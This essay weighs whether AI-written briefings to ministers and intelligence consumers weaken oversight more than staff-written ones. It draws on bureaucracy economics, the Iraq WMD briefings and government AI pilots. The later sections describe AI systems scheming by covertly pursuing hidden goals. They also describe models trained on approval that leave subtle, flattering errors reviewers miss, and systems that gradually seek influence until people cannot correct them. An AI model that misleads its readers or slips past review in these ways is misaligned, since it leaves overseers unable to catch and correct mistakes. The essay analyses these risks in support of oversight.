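# Are AI-written briefings a worse oversight risk than human staff briefings?

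## What briefings do for oversight, and who now writes them

A briefing is a short text that selects and condenses evidence for a decision-maker who will not read the sources. The best-known example is probably the President's Daily Brief, a classified digest that American intelligence officers have produced since 1964. Beth Sanner, who used to run it, told The Cipher Brief that briefers take it every day to a couple of dozen senior officials. British ministers get "submissions", short notes that explain a decision to be made and usually recommend an option. Japanese ministers get draft answers to give in parliament. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of this. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write some of it. It is an open question whether this makes leaders less able to notice and correct problems than when officials, analysts and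 assistants did the writing.

Oversight, in this sense, is the ability of a responsible person to notice that something is going wrong and to correct it. The British government has used nearly the same words about AI itself: one of the guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* is that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". (The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had learned of the growing risks partly from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests AI models. So his view of AI came through a briefing too.)

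Overseers depend heavily on briefings to notice problems. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name Martin describes intelligence work as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can look where they can't. A minister relies on her department in the same way. She may have full legal power to stop a programme, but she won't use it over a problem that was left out of her briefings.

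### From 400 pages to two

In a hypothetical case, a minister must decide by Friday whether to extend the trial of an AI system that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. The evidence runs to 400 pages and consists of an evaluation, the supplier's test results, legal advice, and letters from claimants and charities. The minister will get a two-page briefing. A table in an annex to the evaluation shows that the system wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants overall, but 16% of those with fluctuating illnesses, based on a sample of 90 such people. According to a footnote, the supplier ran the test.

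The official first selects his material. He has a day, so he reads the evaluation's summary and the legal advice, skims the rest, and leaves out the letters because he considers them anecdotal. If he omits the table at this stage, it stays out unless somebody returns to the sources, and the minister can't tell from the two-page briefing that it is missing.

Software can make this cut without anyone intending it. Redbox, a British government tool described further below, converted every file to plain text before a model read it. Its owner, DSIT (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology), acknowledged in its public record of the tool that this conversion could lose headings, tables or footnotes. In this example, the finding sits in a table and a footnote. The file would also have been too long for some of Redbox's models. At 400 words a page, it comes to 160,000 words, or about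 213,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text) at DSIT's rate of three-quarters of a word per token. One model could take in 128,000 tokens at once, another 200,000 and another a million. To use either of the smaller two, someone would have had to remove pages first.

The writer then condenses the findings, so "4% overall, 16% for one group, 90 people, supplier's own test" becomes "error rates in the trial were low". An official could defend that sentence, but it is no use to a minister who would have cared about the 16%. Writers tend to first cut the spread between groups, the sample size and who did the measuring, which a reader needs to judge how far to trust the number.

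The writer then frames the issue by ordering the facts and choosing which options to offer. The note might recommend extending the trial for a year and offer only one alternative, ending it and losing £3 million in savings. If the note doesn't mention extending the trial but exempting people with fluctuating illnesses, the minister would have to think of that herself. Some AI tools let users choose the framing through a setting. Japan's Digital Agency is testing an application that drafts answers to parliamentary questions. Officials can pick a mode that explains a policy's direction or one that takes political considerations into account, according to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials’ parliamentary responses*, which relays The Japan Times.

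Lawyers, the finance team and the head of the unit then read and amend the text before clearing it. Their changes can restore missing material, as when a lawyer who remembers the annex asks for the table back. They can also weaken a warning, as when "may be unlawful" becomes "carries some legal risk" because everyone can accept that wording. This process is also slow. An opinion piece on American intelligence in The Cipher Brief describes analysts who may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination between agencies, validation of sources and approval. Once drafting takes minutes, clearance becomes the slowest step, and there will probably be pressure to shorten it.

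Finally, the minister may or may not read the note. Sanner, who briefed Donald Trump in his first term, recalled that he did not read the Daily Brief but heard it in two or three talks a week, each lasting 30 minutes to an hour. By her account, Bill Clinton took almost no oral briefings but did read. An oral briefing leaves out detail that a written one would keep, but the listener can interrupt. Asking "Who ran this test?" takes five seconds and would recover what the footnote said, provided the briefer knows the file.

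### Three factors of oversight risk

Oversight risk is the chance that a briefing misleads its reader on something that matters, nobody catches the problem in time, and harm follows. Misleading includes using true sentences that leave a false picture, like the one about low error rates. Anyone might catch the problem, including a colleague at clearance, the minister, an auditor or a journalist.

It helps to write the factors down. Let *m* be the share of briefings that mislead on something that matters, *c* the share of those that somebody catches in time, and *h* the average harm from one that nobody catches. The expected harm per briefing is then

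$$m \times (1-c) \times h$$

Accuracy determines only *m*, the share of briefings that mislead. The risk also depends on how many of those people catch. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 6% of staff briefings mislead and people catch 60% of those, which leaves 24 uncaught in every thousand briefings. If AI-written briefings mislead only 3% of the time but people catch just 10% of those, 27 in every thousand go uncaught. Readers would have to catch 20% of the misleading AI briefings to bring that number down to 24.

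The same arithmetic can also favour AI. If people catch fewer than half of the misleading *staff* briefings, an AI with half the error rate poses less risk even if nobody catches any of its mistakes (holding *h* equal). The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often human offices caught misleading briefings when staff wrote them.

We also cannot assume that *h* is equal. A mistake in a note to one minister does less damage than the same mistake in notes to twenty. The factors can affect each other too. If *m* falls, readers may come to trust the writer and check less, which would lower *c*. Even a careful test of summaries against their sources does not measure these effects.

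### Who did the selecting, and who checked it

Arguments about "AI briefings" often conflate three arrangements. In a staff briefing, human officials, analysts or assistants do the research and writing. In a signed AI draft, a model produces the text and a person checks and signs it. In an unchecked AI text, the model's output reaches the reader without human review. "AI-written briefing" covers both the signed draft and the unchecked text, because in both the selection and wording come mainly from a model.

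With a staff briefing, somebody has at least handled the 400 pages and can take questions about them, which isn't true of an unchecked text. The signed draft could be close to either, depending on what the signer did. If he goes through the 400 pages, he uses up much of the time the model saved. If he reads only the two pages, he will catch a garbled sentence or an odd figure, but not a missing table.

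Consult, a British tool that sorts responses to public consultations, gives an idea of what checking looks like in practice. According to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours was the total, they had about a second and a half per response, which is too little to reread them all. Presumably they checked the themes or a sample. That may be sensible for this job, but a reader told that "experts checked it" could easily assume they had read every response.

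Other briefings are also hard to classify as staff-written or AI-written. Britain's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) has a "Submissions Checker" that critiques the argument and evidence in a draft. A note that an official wrote and then ran through it is still a staff briefing. But officials there also paste AI summaries into submissions, and when they do, "their name is on it" (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). A model can also further condense a briefing that staff have finished. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup*, which rests largely on anonymous interviews, that language models now summarise ministers' briefings in Westminster.

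Britain's technology secretary and its AI minister had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to a freedom-of-information response in Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). But the government expects their officials to use AI, so the ministers' own habits are little evidence of who writes their briefings.

### How far AI briefing had gone by late 2026

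On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). It is less clear than the headlines suggest how much of the work the AI did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous". But the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the speech, called the report only "AI-assisted" in its own account, *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

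An "AI-assisted" report, which could be a signed draft or even a staff briefing with some help, is different from one that a machine wrote alone. Even a report written by a machine alone could have had a human reviewer before it went anywhere. We can't tell from any of the four accounts what the report was about, who received it, or whether anyone checked it first. The press versions mostly favour the stronger reading, that a machine wrote it alone. That may well be right, but it would be a mistake to cite this as a known case of a policymaker relying on unchecked AI text.

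The agency's plans are clearer. Semafor reports that Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and teams of AI agents under human officers within a decade. He said the co-workers will help "draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but will not do the analysts' thinking. Key judgments are the conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else, so a tool that drafts them is condensing and framing the assessment. In June, the agency's director, Ratcliffe, promised to take "smart risks" with the technology and added that only people can decide which path to follow (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026).

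The most direct statement about unchecked text is in the Cipher Brief opinion piece, which says some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". The remark comes in a passage about satellite and video imagery, and the author names no examples and gives no count.

Japan's Digital Agency built an AI platform called Gennai, began testing it on its own staff in May 2025, and a year later opened it to about 180,000 employees across all ministries. That figure counts everyone with access, not just those who use it to write briefings. According to the agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project of Government AI "GENNAI"*, the pilot runs until March 2027, with full use to follow in fiscal 2027. Gennai has about 40 applications. In October 2026, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Digital Agency Adds AI Agent to "Gennai" Govt Platform*, the agency added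 agents that carry out a series of tasks from one instruction, such as writing minutes from a meeting recording, summarising them and sending them round the department. The agency's September slides, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), envisage chains of tens to hundreds of steps and commit the government to keeping a human in the loop, but they don't specify which steps the human would check.

Gennai's application for parliamentary answers is the part of the system closest to a ministerial briefing. Departments took an average of 7 hours and 16 minutes to finish drafting answers to questions with advance notice, according to an early 2025 government survey cited in The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants*. The application produces several drafts within minutes from past answers and transcripts, and predicts follow-up questions. Officials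 edit the drafts and give final approval, so these are signed AI drafts.

Staff will also be able to store what they know as shared "skills". Jiji Press' *ＡＩ源内、複数作業を自動化＝政府、「エージェント機能」付与*, the Japanese version of the agent story, gives the example of a veteran staff member's knowledge that a certain legislator tends to ask about data. Parliamentary questions are a form of oversight, and here the model helps the people who have to answer them.

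Britain started earlier and more modestly, with trials in 2023 of Redbox, a tool for searching thousands of documents and turning them into what Computing's *Cabinet Office trials AI chatbot for civil service* called "tailored briefings". By February 2025 it had 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and 10 Downing Street, and was gaining about 150 a week. DSIT advised users to check Redbox's output, and a footer under every response repeated the advice.

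The team behind Redbox retired it in December 2025, but this was not a retreat from AI briefing. Neowin reported that similar tools came with Microsoft packages the government had already bought. A minister wrote in a letter that "more modern, widely available platforms" had superseded several of the pilots the government was closing, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). DBT kept its own version of Redbox under the name DBT Assist. The government had also tried Microsoft's assistant with 20,000 employees in late 2024, according to GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

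*Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, an account by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that 27% of civil servants in the 2025 staff survey said AI saved them an hour or more a week. Neither that figure nor any other here shows how many notes to ministers began as a model's draft. In most of the documented use in Britain and Japan, a person is responsible for checking the text. There is little firm evidence of unchecked AI text reaching a decision-maker, which could mean that it is rare or that nobody is recording it.

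Some people doubt that AI-written briefings are a worse risk. They argue that leaders have always relied on other people's summaries to make decisions, and that a model may write more accurate ones with less of a stake in the outcome. Others argue that AI-written briefings spread wider and faster, resemble one another more, and may have no author who can answer for them or come from a system with aims of its own. On this view, leaders could miss more of what matters even if the briefings contain fewer mistakes.

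## The sceptical view: leaders have always governed through summaries, and AI may write better ones

A minister who turns down an AI-written briefing will get a staff briefing instead, and still won't read the 400 pages behind it. Sceptics therefore compare AI briefings with staff briefings. They argue that leaders have always depended on other people's summaries, often with bad results, and that a language model may summarise better than an official because it has no career to protect. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

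### How doubts disappear on the way up

The sentence "error rates in the trial were low" is an example of what March and Simon (1993, first published 1958) called uncertainty absorption in *Organizations*. Somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes it on without the evidence or the doubts about it. The next reader can't easily disagree, because she hasn't seen the evidence. She can only decide how far to trust the sender, which gives him a good deal of power whatever his rank. March and Simon didn't regard this as misconduct, and an organisation in which every reader went back to the raw evidence would hardly decide anything.

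Suppose the finding about claimants with fluctuating illnesses survives the first round of cuts, and three officials then summarise it in turn. The system wrongly flagged 14 of the 90 people in the sample, or 16%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 24%. The first official writes "about 16%" and drops the range. His manager drops the number and writes "higher for some groups". The head of the unit has room for one line and writes "low overall". Each of them paraphrased the previous version fairly, but the minister is reassured by a finding that the annex presented as a warning.

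In the 1960s several economists worked out what happens to information as it passes through many ranks. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), called it "whispering down the lane", after the children's game in which a sentence changes as it is whispered from one child to the next. Econlib, an economics website, quotes his claim that the error grows "exponentially" with the number of people in the chain. Another Econlib article applies the idea to expert advice, which a patient hears directly from her doctor but the head of a large organisation may hear only through other people.

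Anthony Downs added that officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they tend to report to them what makes themselves look good and soften the rest. He sketched his theory in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) and expanded it into a book three years later. In 1967, Oliver Williamson used the same compounding to explain why firms can't grow without limit, though he was mainly concerned with how control weakens as orders pass down the hierarchy.

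The arithmetic is short. If each of *n* levels passes on a share *r* of what matters, the share that reaches the top is

$$r^n$$

Even if each of five levels passes on 90% of what the leader needs to know (*r* = 0.9), only about 59% reaches the leader (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At *r* = 0.8 the share falls to 33%, and at *r* = 0.95 it rises to 77%.

The sceptic thinks AI could improve on this. A model that read the original files and wrote straight to the minister would be a single level, and it would only have to keep 59% of what matters to do as well as five careful people in a row. But this gain comes from removing levels, so an official with time to read the files and write straight to the minister would achieve it too. Where a model condenses a briefing that staff have already finished, as Dunn reported of Westminster, it adds a sixth level. If it loses information at the same rate as each of the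 other levels, the share that reaches the minister falls to 53%.

The formula is only a rough guide, and the values of *r* here are invented. It assumes that each level's omissions are independent, but people at different desks probably cut the same sorts of thing, so a finding that survives the first two desks may be fairly safe after that. It leaves out the lawyer who asks for the table back, as well as newspaper stories and calls from charities, which can reach a minister without passing through her department. However, it measures only loss, and a level can also add confidence that the evidence never supported.

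### Iraq's weapons in the President's Daily Brief

American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion is probably the best-documented case of staff briefings going wrong. In October 2002 the agencies' joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and had resumed making chemical ones. A presidential commission wrote in *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in its 2005 report, "These assessments were all wrong."

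The commission also examined a limited number of articles from the President's Daily Brief. It found much the same faults as in other intelligence products, "only in a magnified manner". The articles often did not explain how uncertain their judgments were. Some used information from a known fabricator, months after the agencies had circulated a notice about him. Others attributed a claim to multiple sources when it rested very heavily on one. When information contradicted the prevailing view, articles dismissed it as a "cover story" or deliberate deception without justification. Some titles were more alarmist than the text below them.

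The commission blamed part of this on the format, since a short article has little room to express doubt and a headline has none. Repetition made the problem worse, because a president who reads about the same weapon three times in a week will tend to feel that the evidence is growing, even if all three articles go back to one informant. Answers to readers' questions also typically went out in the same format, so one official's curiosity could produce a run of articles that made the topic look more important to all the other readers.

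The October estimate ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, but that didn't solve the problem. The commission thought the length encouraged policymakers to rely on the Key Judgments at the front, which carried fewer caveats. The length also gave the impression that plenty of evidence supported them.

Virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from a single source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about Curveball became known inside the agencies after the October estimate, while Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was trying to strip questionable material from a speech he was about to give to the UN Security Council. Powell was doing what an overseer ought to do, but it didn't work because the people who knew about the doubts didn't tell him.

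So a staff briefing can fail even with many trained analysts behind it and a reader actively looking for weak points. In the oversight-risk formula, both the share of misleading briefings and the share that people caught were bad in this case. But we can't estimate the usual values from one disaster. People investigated this case because it ended so badly, and nobody held a comparable inquiry into the thousands of articles that were roughly right.

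The case also fits poorly with the other half of the sceptic's argument. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments, though it relied partly on the analysts' own accounts, and they had some reason to deny being pressured. It blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis. By its account, the analysts began with a reasonable hypothesis, that a government which had hidden weapons before was hiding them again, and came to presume it was true. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts treated Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets as part of the concealment.

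That mistake takes only a strong starting assumption and a habit of reading everything in light of it. A person can make it without ambition or fear, and a program with no career could presumably make it too. Some of the other failures had simpler remedies than AI. *Case Study* points out that the agencies had no uniform rule for recalling reports from a source who turned out to be a fabricator. An ordinary database that matched citations against a list of withdrawn reports would have helped.

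### What officials in Ethiopia knew

*Hierarchy and Information*, a World Bank working paper by Rogger and Somani (2018), gives a much broader, if less dramatic, picture. Between June and September 2016, their team interviewed 1,831 officials in 382 organisations at the federal, regional and district levels of Ethiopia's government. The officials worked in agriculture, education, health, revenue or trade. The team asked them for basic facts about the places they served, such as a district's population or the number of children in its primary schools, and compared their answers with census, administrative and survey data.

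Forty-nine percent of officials were wrong by at least half of the benchmark value. For a district of 120,000 people, about the median, that means an answer of at most 60,000 or at least 180,000. The share rose to 62% on the subjects that were their own main responsibility. Officials said they didn't know on 23% of the questions. *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2023), the published version, gives the main figure as "over 50 percent".

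The officials had to answer from what they already knew, while someone drafting a note can look the number up, so 49% should not be read as the error rate of staff briefings. But the officials also told the interviewers that they relied mostly on their own and their colleagues' knowledge when making policy decisions. If so, much of what goes wrong in an office probably never appears in a document that anyone could check.

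The researchers also tested whether briefings help. The government sent some of the offices a circular containing the figures that the interviewers would ask about, typically about two weeks before the interviews. A computer randomly chose three of five federal organisations and 41 of about 65 districts to receive it, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Hierarchy and Information* (2019), the trial's entry in a public register of experiments. Every regional office also got the circular, because post to the districts went through the regions.

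Officials in offices that received the circular made errors about a quarter of a standard deviation smaller. If errors followed a bell curve, this would move an official from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 60% of colleagues. That is a useful gain from a sheet of figures, but the result depends on statistical adjustments. The plain comparison between offices with and without the circular showed no effect. The effect appeared once Rogger and Somani adjusted for differences between the officials, their offices and the questions, at 0.28 of a standard deviation in one version and 0.23 in another. They registered the trial more than two years after the fieldwork, so the registration isn't evidence that they chose these adjustments beforehand.

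The whole gain came from badly managed offices. The circular cut errors by 0.87 of a standard deviation in the offices that did least to monitor their own performance. In the better-run 40%, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero, presumably because officials there had already found out what they needed to know.

A second Ethiopian project had less encouraging results. In *Don't Know, Don't Care?*, Agness, Dupas and colleagues (2026) gave local administrators in and around Addis Ababa "report cards" on what residents wanted and how satisfied they were with public services. The report cards changed neither what the administrators knew nor how they spent their budgets. Eighteen months later, the researchers offered new report cards to anyone who would fill in a form. Only 14% would spend five minutes or more on it, and 2% would spend ten. Another 5% spent at least five minutes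 on a form to avoid receiving a report card.

Differences between the two projects may explain the gap. Agness and colleagues point out that the earlier project tested officials on administrative statistics two weeks after the briefing. They instead asked about services and public priorities, between four months and two years afterwards. The earlier project did not test officials again later, so its gains might have faded too.

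These results support one of the sceptic's points, that human offices can operate for years on badly mistaken beliefs, but they don't show that better-written briefings would change this. An administrator who won't spend five minutes getting a report card is unlikely to learn more because a machine wrote it. Neither project tested ministers, who may be more eager to be informed, or at least to avoid looking ignorant in parliament.

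### Yes men

A language model has no career to advance, which might matter because ordinary career incentives can spoil advice even when everyone behaves decently. The economist Canice Prendergast modelled this problem in his 1993 paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"*.

In the model, a manager wants a subordinate to investigate something but has no objective measure of how well he did it. She can only compare his report with her own impression and reward him if the two are close. As long as he has no idea what she thinks, his best guess at her impression is his best guess at the truth, so he has an incentive to investigate thoroughly and report what he finds.

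Now suppose the official has found an error rate of 16%, but gathers from a conversation in the corridor that the minister expects something near 4%. He can earn more by moving his figure towards hers, so he writes "around 10%". She can't correct for this, because she doesn't know exactly what he heard or how much weight he gave it. Worse, she may take the near-agreement as a sign that her own impression was about right.

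The minister wants the truth, and the official is responding to how she rewards him, not acting out of cowardice. The reward that makes him investigate also makes him agree with her, so she can't strengthen one effect without strengthening the other. The employer in Prendergast's model may therefore do better to weaken the link between pay and reports and accept less investigation. Civil services that pay fixed salaries already do something like this, although promotion brings the problem back.

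An office can give a model the 400 pages and leave out the corridor conversation, whereas an official who has worked for the same minister for three years can't forget what she thinks. But this only removes clues about one reader's views. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, which looks a lot like Prendergast's reward scheme. How far the resulting habit of pleasing people carries over into briefings is an empirical question.

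### What a biased adviser can credibly tell

Some advisers want to influence the reader's decision rather than please her. In William Niskanen's account of bureaucracy, for example, departments use their exclusive knowledge of a service's true cost to get bigger budgets than the public interest would justify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the standard analysis of how much useful information such an adviser can still convey.

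Let the right size for next year's fraud-check trial be a number θ between 0 (stop it) and 1 (run it nationwide), with every value equally likely. The official knows θ. The minister doesn't, and she chooses a size *a* after hearing from him. Her loss is (*a* − θ)², so she wants *a* to equal θ. His loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², so he wants a trial larger than the right size by *b*. Both know *b*. He can say anything without penalty, and she can't check it.

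If *b* is 0.05 and the right size is 0.40, he would like her to choose 0.45. He would report 0.45 if she believed his numbers, and 0.50 if she routinely subtracted 0.05. No rule she uses for reading precise numbers will work, because he will always adjust his report to it.

Vague messages can survive. Suppose he may only report "small", "medium" or "large", each covering a range of sizes, and she responds with the midpoint of the range. An official who exaggerates must now push her a whole range higher, and this may be further than he wants. For the messages to be credible, an official whose θ lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between them. His favourite point (the border plus *b*) must then lie halfway between the two midpoints, which works only if each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2*bN*(*N* −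 1). They have to fit on a scale of length 1 with something left over for the first range, so

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

For *b* = 0.05, at most three distinct messages are credible, because three ranges need 0.6 of the scale and four would need 1.2. The ranges are 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1, and the minister responds with 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. For *b* = 0.25, even two ranges would need the entire scale, so she learns nothing from what he says. With *b* = 0 there is no limit, and he can tell her θ itself.

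Counting messages overstates the damage from a small bias. The right-hand column below gives the share of her expected loss that the advice removes, compared with choosing 0.5 without advice.

| Adviser's bias *b* | Most distinct messages | Loss removed by the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0% |

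An official with a bias of 0.05 can report only "small", "medium" or "large", but those reports still remove about four-fifths of the loss. A perfectly disinterested AI would remove the remaining fifth. The sceptic can't promise a large improvement from removing bias if most staff are only a little biased, but the improvement could be very large if many of them have a strong stake in what they write about.

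Self-protection does affect what intelligence agencies tell leaders. Senior policymakers told the Iraq commission that a simple question sometimes took weeks to answer because analysts didn't want to admit that the agencies disagreed. The commission also found that agencies cluttered terrorism briefings with trivia, partly so that nobody could later accuse them of ignoring something. In these examples, self-protection caused delay and clutter, but nobody was pushing a policy.

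In the model, the minister also knows how biased her adviser is. A real minister may have a fair idea of her finance team's bias, but much less idea of a language model's. Suppose she takes every number at face value because she believes her adviser has no bias. If the real bias is 0.05, she ends up 0.05 too high each time, and her expected loss is 0.0025. This is about a sixth of the 0.016 that the wary minister loses with three vague messages, so trusting a slightly biased adviser works quite well. With an unsuspected bias of 0.5, though, she does much worse than she would with no adviser. The sceptic therefore needs some assurance that AI's bias isn't large, but doesn't need it to be zero.

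### Reading everything and running it again

Sceptics also point to things an office can do with a model that it can't easily do with staff, most obviously having it read everything. If the model can take in the whole file, nobody has to make the first cut, in which the official left out the letters. The model still has to reduce 400 pages to two, so the table in the annex may still be dropped.

An office can also have an AI redo a briefing with different instructions or sources. It might ask for the best case against extending the trial, for a version written for a reader who cares mainly about claimants with fluctuating illnesses, or for a version that leaves out a particular source. If someone had removed every report that came from Curveball and asked for the section on mobile biological plants again, the new version would have been almost empty. A human team could do the same, but it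 would take days or weeks, and colleagues might resent having their work examined this way. Somebody would still need to know which reports came from Curveball, and the agencies' own articles sometimes obscured that. A model may also leave out the same thing on every run.

A minister can also question a model more freely than she can question the junior analyst who noticed the 16%. She is unlikely to meet him, his manager might not welcome a direct call from her office, and he might be nervous about contradicting a note that his head of unit had cleared. She can ask a model the same question repeatedly and at any hour without embarrassing anybody. This could recover a lot of what uncertainty absorption removes, if the model still has the full file. If it has only the two-page note, it has no basis for answering a question about the annex, but it may answer anyway.

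She also has to think of the question, and the note about low error rates gives her no reason to ask about fluctuating illnesses. Powell knew that his material had weak spots and looked for them, which most readers of a routine briefing won't do. These advantages are possible, but they help only if offices use them. They also matter little if the model's summaries are less accurate than those of staff, which has to be measured.

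### Can leaders manage an adviser who knows more than they do?

The sceptical view rests on a general argument from economics. A person who delegates work (the principal) nearly always knows less about it than the person who does it (the agent). Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, note that standard models of hierarchy assume this. Patients manage despite knowing less than their doctors, and new ministers manage despite knowing less than their permanent secretaries. On this view, an AI that knows more than its reader is another well-informed agent.

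In a model by Dixit (2006), officials know what it costs to provide a public service, but their ruler doesn't. The ruler can get honest reports only by letting officials keep some of the gains, which economists call a rent. Rulers who mainly want to plunder the country are less willing to share, so they tolerate worse services.

Robin Hanson, an economist, used this sort of reasoning in a 2019 exchange about AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in *What failure looks like* that societies might gradually hand decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals or seek influence for themselves, until people could no longer change course. Hanson replied that Christiano was describing agency failure, which already has a large literature, and that he saw nothing in the account to suggest that such failures become far worse when agents are smarter than their principals.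 Clever agents may collect larger rents, but their principals usually still gain from employing them.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found that it didn't settle the matter. Few of the models have a principal who is much less capable than the agent, and their results tend to change when a detail of the set-up changes. The models measure harm by the agent's rents, which is too narrow if the worry is losing control. They also typically assume that courts will enforce contracts and that agents work for pay.

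For briefings, the last assumption is probably the most important. A minister can influence a human adviser because he wants things that she can give or take away. Dixit's ruler gets the truth by offering a share of the gains, but a department can't offer a language model a bonus, or punish it, in any sense that these theories rely on. This partly undercuts the sceptic's best point, that a model has no career and so lacks an official's reason to flatter the minister. An official's career also gives him a reason to stop her from giving parliament a false number, because she will find out who supplied it, and the model lacks that reason too.

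Hanson's side can reasonably reply that employers use pay and punishment because they can't directly change what an employee wants. AI developers can alter a model's behaviour directly through training, so they may not need such incentives. Their absence matters only if training can't reliably produce a model that writes solely to inform the reader. In that case it matters a great deal, because the department has little else to fall back on.

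A department can still replace the model, and switching suppliers is easier than removing a permanent secretary. The prospect of losing a government contract also gives the supplier a reason to care about accuracy. But a supplier answers for its product's general record, whereas an official answers for each note with his name on it. And a department can replace either of them for misleading the minister only if somebody notices.

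The agency argument rests on the assumption that staff know more than their leaders. In Ethiopia, Rogger and Somani found that district officials were closer to the benchmark figures than central officials, by about a third of a standard deviation. But within any one office, staff knew no more than their managers, and the local advantage vanished in the districts with the weakest monitoring. A leader may be right to prefer staff briefings because her officials know things that aren't in the files, but in a badly run department they may have no such knowledge.

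## The worried view: why AI briefings could be worse even if human ones are bad

People who worry about AI briefings can accept almost everything the sceptic says about human ones. Their claim is about *c* in the oversight-risk formula, the share of misleading briefings that somebody catches in time. They think a model may make mistakes that a minister and her staff rarely notice. The most alarming version involves a model with aims of its own, but the argument applies to some extent even to systems that intend no harm.

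### Mistakes that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute make a careful case for this view, though on a narrower subject. They ask what would happen if AI systems took over most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The research would lead to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that even if the AI systems doing the research aren't sabotaging anything, the assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong.

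Their argument applies to tasks that have no clear test of success and that people judge badly. They exclude writing because readers can give reliable feedback on it. But readers can't rate what a briefing leaves out, so the note on the benefit trial could read well and still omit the table about claimants with fluctuating illnesses.

Human researchers make errors on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers would find AI's errors harder to spot, and the one that applies best to briefings is that models are optimised for approval. Training makes a mistake rarer only if the people whose ratings help to train the model notice it, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that people miss.

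Suppose a model makes 100 errors before this training. Fifty are obvious, and reviewers catch 80% of them. The other 50 are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. Reviewers therefore catch 45 errors and miss 55. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch only about 17% of the errors, down from 45%, but they also miss fewer, about 42 instead of 55.

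So a lower catch rate doesn't by itself make the model more dangerous. To do that, training would have to create subtle errors, which it might do if raters prefer them. A rater could easily prefer "error rates in the trial were low" to a sentence with a sample size and a caveat about the supplier. If training raised the subtle errors from 50 to 70 and cut the obvious ones to 5, the total would fall from 100 to 75, but reviewers would miss 64 errors instead of 55. Officials also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that it shapes AI work more strongly than human work.

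Reviewers also know roughly what mistakes people make, but a model may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file's name, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. Similarly, a head of unit will check whether an official softened a warning or used last year's figure, but probably not whether the source's footnotes reached the writer. A person reading the file would have seen the footnotes, but Redbox's file conversion could lose them. This reason for worry therefore applies to briefings too, although reviewers should get better at spotting a model's odd mistakes with practice, at least until the supplier replaces the model.

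Models that share training data, methods and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may also make the same mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system writes ten papers, each suggesting that its successor is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would be, even if the system describes the uncertainty in each one fairly. Similarly, a minister might get one note from her own department and another from the finance ministry, and take their agreement as confirmation when the same model drafted both. How often this would mislead her depends on how much models' mistakes overlap, which would have to be measured.

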